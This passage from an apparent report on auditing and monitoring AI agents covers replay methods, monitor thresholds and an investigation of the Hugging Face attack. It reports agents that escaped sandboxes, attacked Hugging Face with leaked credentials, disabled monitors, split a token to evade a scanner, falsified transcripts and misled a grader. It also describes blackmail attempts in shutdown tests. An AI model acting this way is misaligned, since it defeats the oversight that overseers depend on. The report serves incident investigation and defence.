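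In one arithmetic problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. The correct steps give 30, 40 and 70, and the decoded vectors had these numbers at the top of their lists, in that order. Across the four combinations of model and method, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete correct solution this way in 65 to 93% of the problems the model answered correctly, but in only 24 to 36% of those it answered wrongly. Solutions taken from other problems matched 2 to 8% of the time, so chance explains little of the result.

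The researchers mainly recovered the results of intermediate steps. Signs such as plus and times rarely appeared. In three of the four combinations, the numbers that went into each step were mostly missing too, so the researchers had to take them from the question. Without the numbers from the question, the success rate in those three fell to between 8 and 17%.

An auditor usually won't know the correct solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried a second method. They guessed which calculation each vector contained, changed one number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. If Carmen did 6 crosswords instead of 3, for example, the decoded 30 should become 60. They made three checks for each step. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found a solution that passed at least one check per step in 93% of correct answers, but one that passed all three in only 67%.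 Coconut on Llama scored up to 49 percentage points lower.

The method also worked much less well on wrong answers, which an auditor is most likely to be investigating. It required every number in a problem to be different and to fit in one token, which would rule out most account numbers.

Other studies point to similar limits. In 2025, CODI's developers found the results of intermediate steps among the top five decoded tokens on problems the model got right. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) looked for intermediate values in CODI on chains of calculations. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, it found them in tasks with fewer than three steps. Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, which may keep their vectors close to words, so projection may fail on a model that learned to reason in vectors from the start of its training.

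### Checking that a reading is right

A reading that fits the facts may still be wrong about what the model used. The best check is to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted, as in the spider experiment. The auditor should also make a random change of the same size, because any large disturbance could alter the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Opus 4.6. They asked for a random odd number, but the developer's instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the autoencoder's descriptions. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers would be penalised, turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd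 numbers more often, and this worked better than adding a random vector. In another test, they tried to change the rhyme the model had planned for a poem and succeeded only about half the time.

Another check is to try the method on a model with a hidden fact that the testers already know. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Automated auditors with the autoencoder could identify the cause of the model's behaviour even without its training data. But the output of an autoencoder at a later layer often mentioned individual biases and never the scoring system behind them, so an auditor using only that layer would have missed the explanation. A company could run a similar test by training a copy of its payments agent to favour one supplier, then checking whether the method detects this in the altered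 copy and not in the original.

The auditor also has to test whether a decoder invents plausible text. The auditor can directly check the decoder's claims about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several nearby tokens. These results are only indirect evidence about claims that nobody can check, such as what the model intended. The auditor could also give the decoder the model's activations from reading an invoice whose account numbers match. If the decoder still reports a mismatch, it is probably guessing.

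### Two Claude transcripts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model was told not to use macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code) in a task. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The autoencoder's descriptions presented the line as a trick to mislead a grader that the model assumed would check its work. None of this appeared in the model's written output, so a reader of the transcript could take the line for a careless mistake.

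On this reading, the model tried to deceive its grader, which is more serious than breaking a rule and mislabelling the result. The false line supports this reading because it would matter mainly to someone checking for macros. The experiment with odd and even numbers shows that such descriptions can capture a model's awareness of rewards, but it used a different model and can't confirm what happened in this transcript.

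During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, reading the model's internal states made one of its behaviours look less sinister. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like a lie about the tool's output.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the tool ran and relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. To check whether the model had relied on its earlier answer, the researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, and found that the earlier answer had influenced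 the output more than the tool's result. The user still received a misleading report, but this cause would need a different fix from deliberate lying.

### What a replay needs

The auditor recomputes activations by feeding the whole recorded run, including what the agent wrote, through the model. To check whether the agent would make the same decision again, the auditor gives the model only what it had received before the decision and lets it continue. This second replay requires more records.

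| What to keep | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, or the provider's commitment to keep that version available | A newer version may decide differently |
| The exact input, after any compaction or clearing of old results | The replay may include text that the model could no longer see |
| Hidden reasoning and caches from earlier steps | The model may lack information that it relied on |
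| Sampling settings and the random seed (the number that determines the software's random choices) | The software may pick different tokens |
| Every tool result, in order | The register may have changed since the payment |
| Versions of the harness, the software that runs the model and the hardware | The prompt format or the rounding may differ |

The harness can return the recorded tool results as long as the agent makes the same calls. If the agent makes a new call, there is no recorded result to return, so the auditor needs a test copy of the register and a dummy bank. A replay connected to the real bank could pay the invoice again.

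Even with all these records, identical inputs can produce different outputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a machine that kept three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may change too.

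Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had this problem in their odd-number experiment. Whether Opus 4.6 gave odd or even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and on rounding, and the result did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API. They suggest the artificial set-up may be the cause. Whatever the cause, an auditor who can't reproduce a decision shouldn't conclude from this alone that the log is false.

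### Re-running with one thing changed

A single replay may differ by chance, so the auditor should run many. Suppose the agent pays the wrong account, the one given in an email, in 40 of 50 replays. The auditor then removes the sentence "Pay today to avoid a late fee" from the email, and the agent pays that account in 22 of 50 replays. The difference is 36 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 54, so the sentence very probably makes this agent more likely to pay the wrong account.

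The auditor still can't say that the sentence caused the original payment, because the agent often pays the wrong account without it. By the formula used for hint tests, the sentence accounts for at least (0.80 − 0.44) / 0.80 = 45% of the wrong payments in the first set of replays. That evidence could reasonably lead a company to change its procedures, but it would be weak grounds for telling a court why this particular payment went wrong.

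A change that makes no difference is also hard to interpret. If the email's urgent tone and its official-looking letterhead would each persuade the agent on its own, removing only one would have no effect. The auditor would have to remove them separately and then together. If the agent never repeats the original action in 50 replays, the action could still have a probability of up to about 6%, or the replay could be missing something that the model originally received.

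An auditor with access to a model's activations can edit them instead of changing its input. Gurnee and colleagues did this in a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the parts of its activations that corresponded to words such as "fake" and "fictional". In another 180 runs, it mentioned a test only 3% of the time and attempted blackmail 13 times. Recognising the test was therefore probably one reason it behaved well in the original runs. It wasn't the only reason, since the model still declined in 93% of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds.

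## Monitoring agents while they work

A live monitor works while the agent is running, when someone can still block a payment or stop the agent. Replaying a decision 50 times may help explain a payment, but only after the money has gone.

### When the monitor runs

Some monitors check an action before the harness carries it out. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode that works this way. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. The agent has to wait for each review, so it makes sense to check only the riskier calls.

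A monitor can also read each action afterwards, which doesn't slow the agent down, or follow a whole session and pause it if the overall direction looks wrong. The table shows what each type of monitor could do about the €12,400 supplier payment.

| When the monitor runs | What it could do about the payment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Hold the payment because the account isn't in the register | Delays every call it checks |
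| After the action | Prompt staff to ask the bank for the money back | May be too late |
| Over the whole session | Notice that the agent read the register's account number and then used another | Costs more, and a pattern may take several steps to appear |

A company that uses a hosted model can usually monitor only the model's tool calls and messages, while the provider can also monitor its full reasoning and activations.

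### When each step looks harmless

A monitor that judges actions one at a time can approve every step of a harmful plan. Suppose the payments agent, which is allowed to pay up to €15,000 at a time, splits a €42,000 invoice into three payments of €14,000, each within the limit. If the agent could also edit the supplier register, it could first change the supplier's account number, and a payment to the new account would pass a check against the register.

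OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident from a trial of a model built to work for long periods without supervision. The model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its task, and it tried to recover them from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and had its program join them as it ran, which kept the scanner from detecting the token. A monitor given only the second attempt might have found nothing wrong, but one that also had a record of the blocked attempt could have inferred why the token was split.

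OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. The user knows the task best but wants it finished and may not know the company's security rules. In serious cases, a second person should probably decide whether to resume.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones, but gives no numbers. In one missed case, the model ran a command to kill every process it was allowed to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so the low severity seems partly due to luck.

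A harmful sequence can also involve several agents. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent found 14 exposed user credentials and posted them on an improvised message board, where agents in other test runs could get them. A monitor that read each session separately might detect one agent searching and another logging in but miss the connection. To find it, the monitor would have to check for the same credential or file across sessions.

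### Ten harmful sessions in a million

Harmful sessions are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones:

real alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Staff receive about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are for harmful sessions. If each alert takes 10 minutes to review, they spend about 170 hours reviewing them all.

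Now suppose the agents' reasoning becomes unreadable and the monitor catches only 50% of the harmful sessions, with the same rate of false alarms. Staff receive about 1,005 alerts, of which 5 are real. The total has barely changed, so a team that tracks only the number of alerts wouldn't notice that the monitor is missing more harmful sessions. To detect this, the team would have to test the monitor regularly with harmful sessions it had staged.

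The company could try to get back to 90% by lowering the monitor's threshold. Many monitors give each session a suspicion score and flag every session that scores above a threshold. Lowering it also flags more harmless sessions, and how many more depends on how much the scores of harmful and harmless sessions overlap. This example assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, and it measures scores in standard deviations above the average for harmless sessions.

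1. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% puts the threshold at 3.09.
2. The monitor now catches half of the harmful sessions, so their average score is also 3.09.
3. To catch 90% of them, the threshold has to be 1.28 below their average, at 1.81.
4. About 3.5% of harmless sessions score above 1.81, which means about 35,250 false alerts.

| | Readable reasoning | Unreadable, same threshold | Unreadable, looser threshold |
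|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions caught | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| False alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 35,250 |
| Alerts for each real one | 112 | 201 | About 3,900 |
| Review time at 10 minutes each | 170 hours | 170 hours | 5,900 hours |

The monitorability score from earlier, which multiplies the true positive rate by the true negative rate, would fall only from 0.90 in the first column to 0.87 in the last, but staff would have 35 times as much work. With real scores, the increase in work could be much smaller or larger.

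A stronger and more expensive model could reduce the work by reviewing the alerts before any person sees them. If it dismissed 98% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the real ones, staff would receive about 700 false alerts and eight or nine real ones. But the second model needs evidence the first one lacked, such as the bank's records. If both relied on the same unreadable reasoning, they would probably make many of the same mistakes.

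OpenAI has faced this trade-off with its monitor for long sessions. It made the first version deliberately conservative and has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often. OpenAI's account doesn't include a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't calculate how much work the alerts create or how many real alerts staff might overlook.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic monitor

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI monitored many of its main reinforcement learning runs and "a significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It did not run these monitors on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the attack. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calls close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring".

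OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a new system:

1. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it generates.
2. If they find something suspicious, automated investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. These use more computing than the classifiers.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern.
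4. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The two 30-minute periods add up to an hour, plus however long the system takes to detect the problem. In the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents posted Hugging Face's live credentials on their message board just 29 minutes after uploading a malicious dataset. Staff could therefore follow the procedure exactly and still be too late. A company needs to check irreversible actions before they are carried out.

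When OpenAI announced the system, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools. Its technical report aims more broadly to cover every workload in which a model has tools. To achieve this, the monitors must also stay on. In October, The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. An auditor should compare the harness's list of sessions with the monitor's list and ask about any session missing from the monitor's list.

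OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run it, though the amount varies a lot between workloads. If running an agent cost a company $10,000 a month, a similar monitoring system would add about $2,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, so readers can't work out the overall cost from the 20% figure.

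Anthropic has made similar changes after its own incidents. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company introduced real-time classifiers to stop models that try to escape their test environments. He gives no figures for how often the classifiers succeed or raise false alarms.

### Would the new monitor have caught the attack?

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through the monitor, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

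The claim is plausible for this attack because the agents often stated explicitly what they were doing. One wrote, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A monitor that reads the reasoning should be able to flag such a statement.

But OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew what had happened. It says it used that knowledge to make its monitor better at detecting the behaviour in the incident. It describes this improvement as part of its review of past runs and doesn't say whether the system in the paging test benefited. If it did, the test shows that OpenAI can now recognise this attack, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would recognise a different one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate with the claim. A monitor that paged staff about every cybersecurity test would have caught the attack too, but staff would soon have started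 ignoring its alerts.

The timing in the test is also unclear. In OpenAI's timeline, the agents reached the public internet early on July 8, about three days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. If the monitor had paged staff within 30 minutes of the agents reaching the internet, the warning would have come much more than 30 hours before the breach. The test seems to count a later event as the escape, perhaps on July 9, when agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI should explain how the monitor assessed the earlier internet access.

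Outside testers could check the claim by running the same version of the monitor, at the same threshold, on recordings of attacks its developers had not seen. They should mix these with many harmless sessions and publish both error rates: the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless sessions flagged. Some of the recordings should come from models such as Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

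Even if the alert had come when OpenAI says it would have, someone would still have had to stop the agents, and that might not have happened. OpenAI's staff received warnings in the weeks before the attack and did not recognise how serious the activity was.

### From an alert to a decision

On September 20, an incident that OpenAI did not know about in advance tested the new system. During a training run, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the network controls and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Today, the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

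Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the automatic stop OpenAI expected never happened, and that this left people unsure whether the run was meant to end. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they should have paused the run about two hours earlier.

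OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services the same way. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor had rated some of them as less severe than OpenAI expected. Some alerts were also misread because, when an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, its attempt to reach the internet appeared to have failed, even though requests had left the sandbox. For a security team, whether a request got out matters more than whether the agent received a useful answer.

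Responders can make this kind of mistake when they rely on an automated explanation of an alert. Kahn reports that Ryan Greenblatt and the other outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they needed AI models to analyse it. Greenblatt said the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and that it missed key details. An alert should therefore include the original tool call and its result, and the agent's exact words where they are available, so that the responder can check the explanation.

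Responders also need to know what the agent was supposed to do. A network scan might be part of a cybersecurity test or a sign that the agent has gone outside the test. The people running the test are the most likely to know which, but OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers in charge of the evaluation, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). A company can attach to each alert a short description of the task, the systems the agent may use and the actions that need approval.

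Kahn argues that strict permissions and network monitoring are more sensible than relying on agents' reasoning, since companies manage human employees without reading their minds. Permissions can prevent some actions without anyone having to interpret an alert. But they don't help much when an agent misuses access it legitimately has, as in the €12,400 payment, so a company also needs monitoring.

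Someone on duty also needs the authority to act. OpenAI says the staff it pages are allowed to end the experiments concerned, and it is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. It also plans clearer rules on who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. Pausing should require less approval than restarting. If the employee on call wrongly stops the payments agent overnight, some suppliers are paid a few hours late, but if that employee has to wait until morning for a manager's permission to stop it, the agent could make hundreds of wrong payments.

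## Reconstructing an incident from the records

After an agent is stopped, an investigator has to work out what it did and why from whatever records exist, and these may be incomplete, hard to read or false.

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They divide the causes of an agent incident into three kinds. System factors, such as training data, standing instructions and the harness's code, are in place before the task begins. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as the tools and information available to the agent. Cognitive errors are mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. They come last in the chain and result partly from the other two kinds of cause.

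Testing each possible cause takes a different record, as the €12,400 supplier payment shows.

| Possible cause | Kind | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions never said that the register overrides an email | System | The version of the instructions in use that day |
| The email contained text planted to mislead the agent | Contextual | The exact email the agent received |
| The agent had permission to pay accounts outside the register | Contextual | The list of its permissions |
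| The agent saw both account numbers and misjudged which was current | Cognitive | Its written reasoning, checked against replays |

The third row matters more to the company than the last, because removing that permission would have prevented the payment whatever the agent believed. An investigator who looked only for the agent's mistake might stop at the last row.

### The procedure and the questions

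An investigation can follow seven steps.

1. Preserve the records. Copy the logs, transcripts and any caches before anyone restarts or cleans a machine, keep the model version, and suspend automatic deletion.
2. Fix the time range. Start well before the first known harmful action, and move the start back if earlier signs turn up.
3. Link identities. Work out which agent run, account and model version stand behind each name in the logs.
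4. Build a timeline. Convert all times to one time zone, and mark which are exact and which are estimates.
5. Compare independent sources. Look for actions that appear in one organisation's records but not in another's.
6. Examine the reasoning. Read it next to the actions, and treat it as a claim about causes that still needs testing.
7. State what is missing. List the records that nobody could supply and the questions this leaves open.

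The first step, preserving the evidence, can conflict with repairing things quickly. Wiping a compromised machine makes it safe to use again, but it also destroys any evidence that hasn't been copied.

In July 2026, METR proposed a set of questions for independent investigators to ask after an incident. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher then applied most of them to the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They asked which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything, and whether they worked together.

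The proposal also includes three questions that the investigation did not address: whether the behaviour belongs to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. These questions require evidence from other incidents, new experiments and the training runs, so records of a single incident could not have settled them.

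### The attack and the warnings before it

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of their tasks were impossible, and agents looking for a way around them discovered that they could use an internal server that supplied software packages to leave each other messages and reach the internet. About 1,200 agents used the server as a message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

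OpenAI's staff had already seen parts of this behaviour in the preceding weeks.

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent using a message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| June 27 | After an alert about scanning inside the research network, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that used the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
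| July 5 | After an outage, signs that the server's administrator controls had been compromised | Took the server offline, kept its storage, revoked credentials and built a replacement |

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board on the replacement server.

The July 5 response treated the incident as a security flaw in a server. Staff closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the server's developer, but they did not address the agents' habit of looking for such routes and telling each other about them. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not then know about the message board or see why the messages mattered. The responders on June 27 did know about the board, so the company had the information eight days before the second alert.

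A search for earlier alerts about the same server would probably have connected the two. This check takes little effort and belongs in the second step of the procedure, because an earlier alert is a reason to move the start of the time range back. Someone could also have read the messages on the old server, because OpenAI had kept its storage.

### Matching the two companies' records

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

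On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity connected with the package server. The activity came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. This was separate from the Hugging Face attack, and at first nothing linked the two. While investigating, responders found that agents had stored files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On July 20, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face again.

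The two companies then found three things in common:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.
- The name of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So did the same Organization 1 account.

The first match, on credentials, was suggestive, but two unrelated attackers can obtain the same credentials. OpenAI says only that this match made a shared incident possible. The other two matches are much stronger evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use both an internal OpenAI server and the storage account that OpenAI's agents were using. Making the connection required both companies to keep ordinary details, such as server and account names, and someone to compare them, but it did not require the agents' reasoning.

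The match also involved some luck. It might have taken longer if the later attack on OpenAI's own systems had not set off an alert, though OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed the server's name or whether it recognised whose server it was.

Hugging Face's records also help to establish when the attack ended. According to its technical timeline, the company cut off the attackers' access on July 13. Wijk and colleagues found the same event in the transcripts, where agents noted that their credentials had stopped working. This is good evidence because the two records come from different organisations.

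OpenAI's timeline and the METR and Redwood report agree closely on several other times. For example, both put the first command that agents ran on Hugging Face's systems at about 16:00 UTC on July 11. This agreement is weaker evidence that the times are correct, because both accounts draw on data from OpenAI.

The two reports also differ in places. OpenAI says an agent found 14 valid Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while Wijk and colleagues say it found two working ones. Neither report explains the difference. OpenAI also dates the first entry on the new message board to 16:01 UTC on July 8, while Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00. They add that the agent that posted it had learned to create entries about seven hours earlier, so OpenAI probably counted one of its early tests. An investigator who combined the two timelines without checking what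 each one counted could easily conclude that there were two different events.

### Getting enough of the transcripts

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. On the first visit they started with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI added about 200 more. All of them included the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the attack steps it already knew about.

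To find out how much was missing, the investigators took random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the tool call that had written each one. They found the call for only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and a larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the messages about the attack. The set of 285 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, therefore left out most of what the investigators wanted to study.

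For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the main board's location, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators then repeated their test with 100 new messages.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
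| Found neither | 1 |

From this, Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the share with an exact match runs from about 86% to 97%, but the improvement over the first set is far too large to be chance. Investigators who select records by looking for what they expect tend to get a set that confirms it. Using a neutral rule, such as taking every run that touched a certain server, gives them a better chance of finding what they did not expect.

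Much of the missing activity was lost when an agent's working environment reset. A reset removed recent entries from the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent later came across messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. The transcripts explained messages on the board, and in this case the board also filled a gap in the transcript.

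The 90% figure covers only the main board. Agents also communicated elsewhere on the package server and on outside services, though Wijk and colleagues think this was a small share of the total.

The board could also have been altered. By the time OpenAI copied it on July 20, agents had gained enough control over the server to edit or delete messages. The investigators found failed attempts to do this but no successful ones, and they think the agents had little reason to try. They consider it unlikely that the copy was materially changed but can't rule it out. A copy made before July 19 would have removed most of this doubt.

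### Where the time range stopped

OpenAI investigated the period from June 26 to July 13. It chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day, and the second because that was the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face.

These limits are reasonable for studying the attack, but they leave out much of its history. OpenAI's timeline begins on April 20, when agents wrote the first known file to the server, and the first message followed on May 12. The investigators received only one transcript from before July 6 and did not examine the attack on OpenAI's systems that continued until July 19. Their report therefore explains what the agents did in July much better than how they came to do it.

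OpenAI has since reviewed some of the earlier training and says that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the model sometimes earned rewards for it. Outsiders have not checked this against the training records.

### Linking names and estimating times

Agents on the board chose their own names, often based on their task number, and nothing stopped one from posting under another's name. On July 13, an agent did this by accident and caused an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 of them had published keys and signed 429 messages. A signature could show that the same key holder sent two messages, but not which agent run held the key.

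The investigators made that link by searching the transcripts for the tool call that produced each message. With the smaller set, they weren't sure that a name always referred to the same agent. The larger set let them trace nearly every message they tried, and they concluded that names were usually consistent.

Working out when things happened was harder. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times in the time available. Wijk and colleagues looked for points where the real time appeared in an agent's transcript, for example in the output of a command, and spaced the steps between those points evenly.

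Suppose an agent's transcript shows the time as 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 260. The 60 steps took 30 minutes, so spacing them evenly puts step 220 at 14:10. But if step 210 was a slow command that took 20 minutes, the other 59 steps shared the remaining 10 minutes, and step 220 happened at about 14:23.

The investigators tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and measuring the error. Half of the errors were under about 12 seconds and 99.8% were under five minutes, but the largest was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is a poor guide to accuracy in long stretches without any. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions. Where the investigators had estimated these times, they were correct to within a few minutes.

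These times are accurate enough to show that most agents joined the attack during the morning of July 11, but perhaps not to show which of two agents made a discovery first. The report mentions several agents that seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent usually credited with the method, and it gives inaccurate times as one possible explanation. A harness that records the time beside every tool call would have avoided the problem with little extra work.

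### Reading the messages

OpenAI's copy of the relevant part of the server held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of them began with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages. Most were fragments of larger files, which agents had split because each entry could hold only a short text. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files.

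The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 (77%). The rest were incomplete or damaged. Decoding only restored a file to a form that a person or program could open. The investigators ran or inspected far fewer files than they decoded, so the share that people have understood is below 77%.

The ordinary messages used English words, but outsiders could rarely follow them. The first message on the main board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent was asking for ideas because no other part of the program used the output of the flaw it had to exploit, which made its task impossible. A reader would need to know what the agent was working on to understand this.

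Some terms had special meanings. A "flag" in these tests is a piece of data that an agent has to retrieve to prove it has broken in.

| Word on the board | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Poisoned | The agent had already seen its flag by a forbidden route and expected the scorer to disqualify it |
| Causal | The scorer would check how an agent got its flag, as well as whether the flag was right |
| Oracle | Probably the information that an experiment would give the other agents |
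| HOLD | Other agents should wait before changing something |

The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was usually the name of an agent. They never worked out what some other phrases meant.

Other agents often seemed to understand very short messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that copies of the same model, working on similar tasks, may share enough context to fill in the gaps. If so, an investigator can't learn to interpret the messages from their text alone. In this case, it helped most to read the writer's reasoning just before it posted a message and the reader's reasoning just after.

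### AI analysts and their mistakes

The investigators relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, label behaviour and write up the findings. The investigators estimate that this used about $400,000 of API credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits free.

The analysts produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it said that the first might have overstated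 how bad the behaviour was, partly because other agents had approved it.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst created a further problem, because about 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on it. Wijk and colleagues did not catch an analyst lying, but they are not confident that they would have. Having another developer's model do part of the work would reduce this risk, though OpenAI might be reluctant to give a competitor's model access to raw reasoning.

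A team that has to rely on AI analysts can measure how much they miss. Suppose people have confirmed a behaviour in 30 transcripts, and the analysts, who aren't told which ones, find 24 of them. The analysts detect about 80% of cases, so if they report 96 real cases in the whole set, the true number is probably nearer 120. This assumes that the confirmed cases are as hard to spot as the others. Often they will be easier, because they are the ones people found first, and then the true number will be higher than 120.

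Investigators should also keep the original entries beside every summary. The anecdotes most likely to mislead readers of the METR and Redwood report are those the investigators could not check in the transcript themselves, and the report often identifies them.

### Transcripts with false entries

The agents believed that a program would check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained their flags in the permitted way. OpenAI did not use such a check, but the belief gave the agents a reason to make their transcripts look better, and at least 20% expressed a clear interest in doing so.

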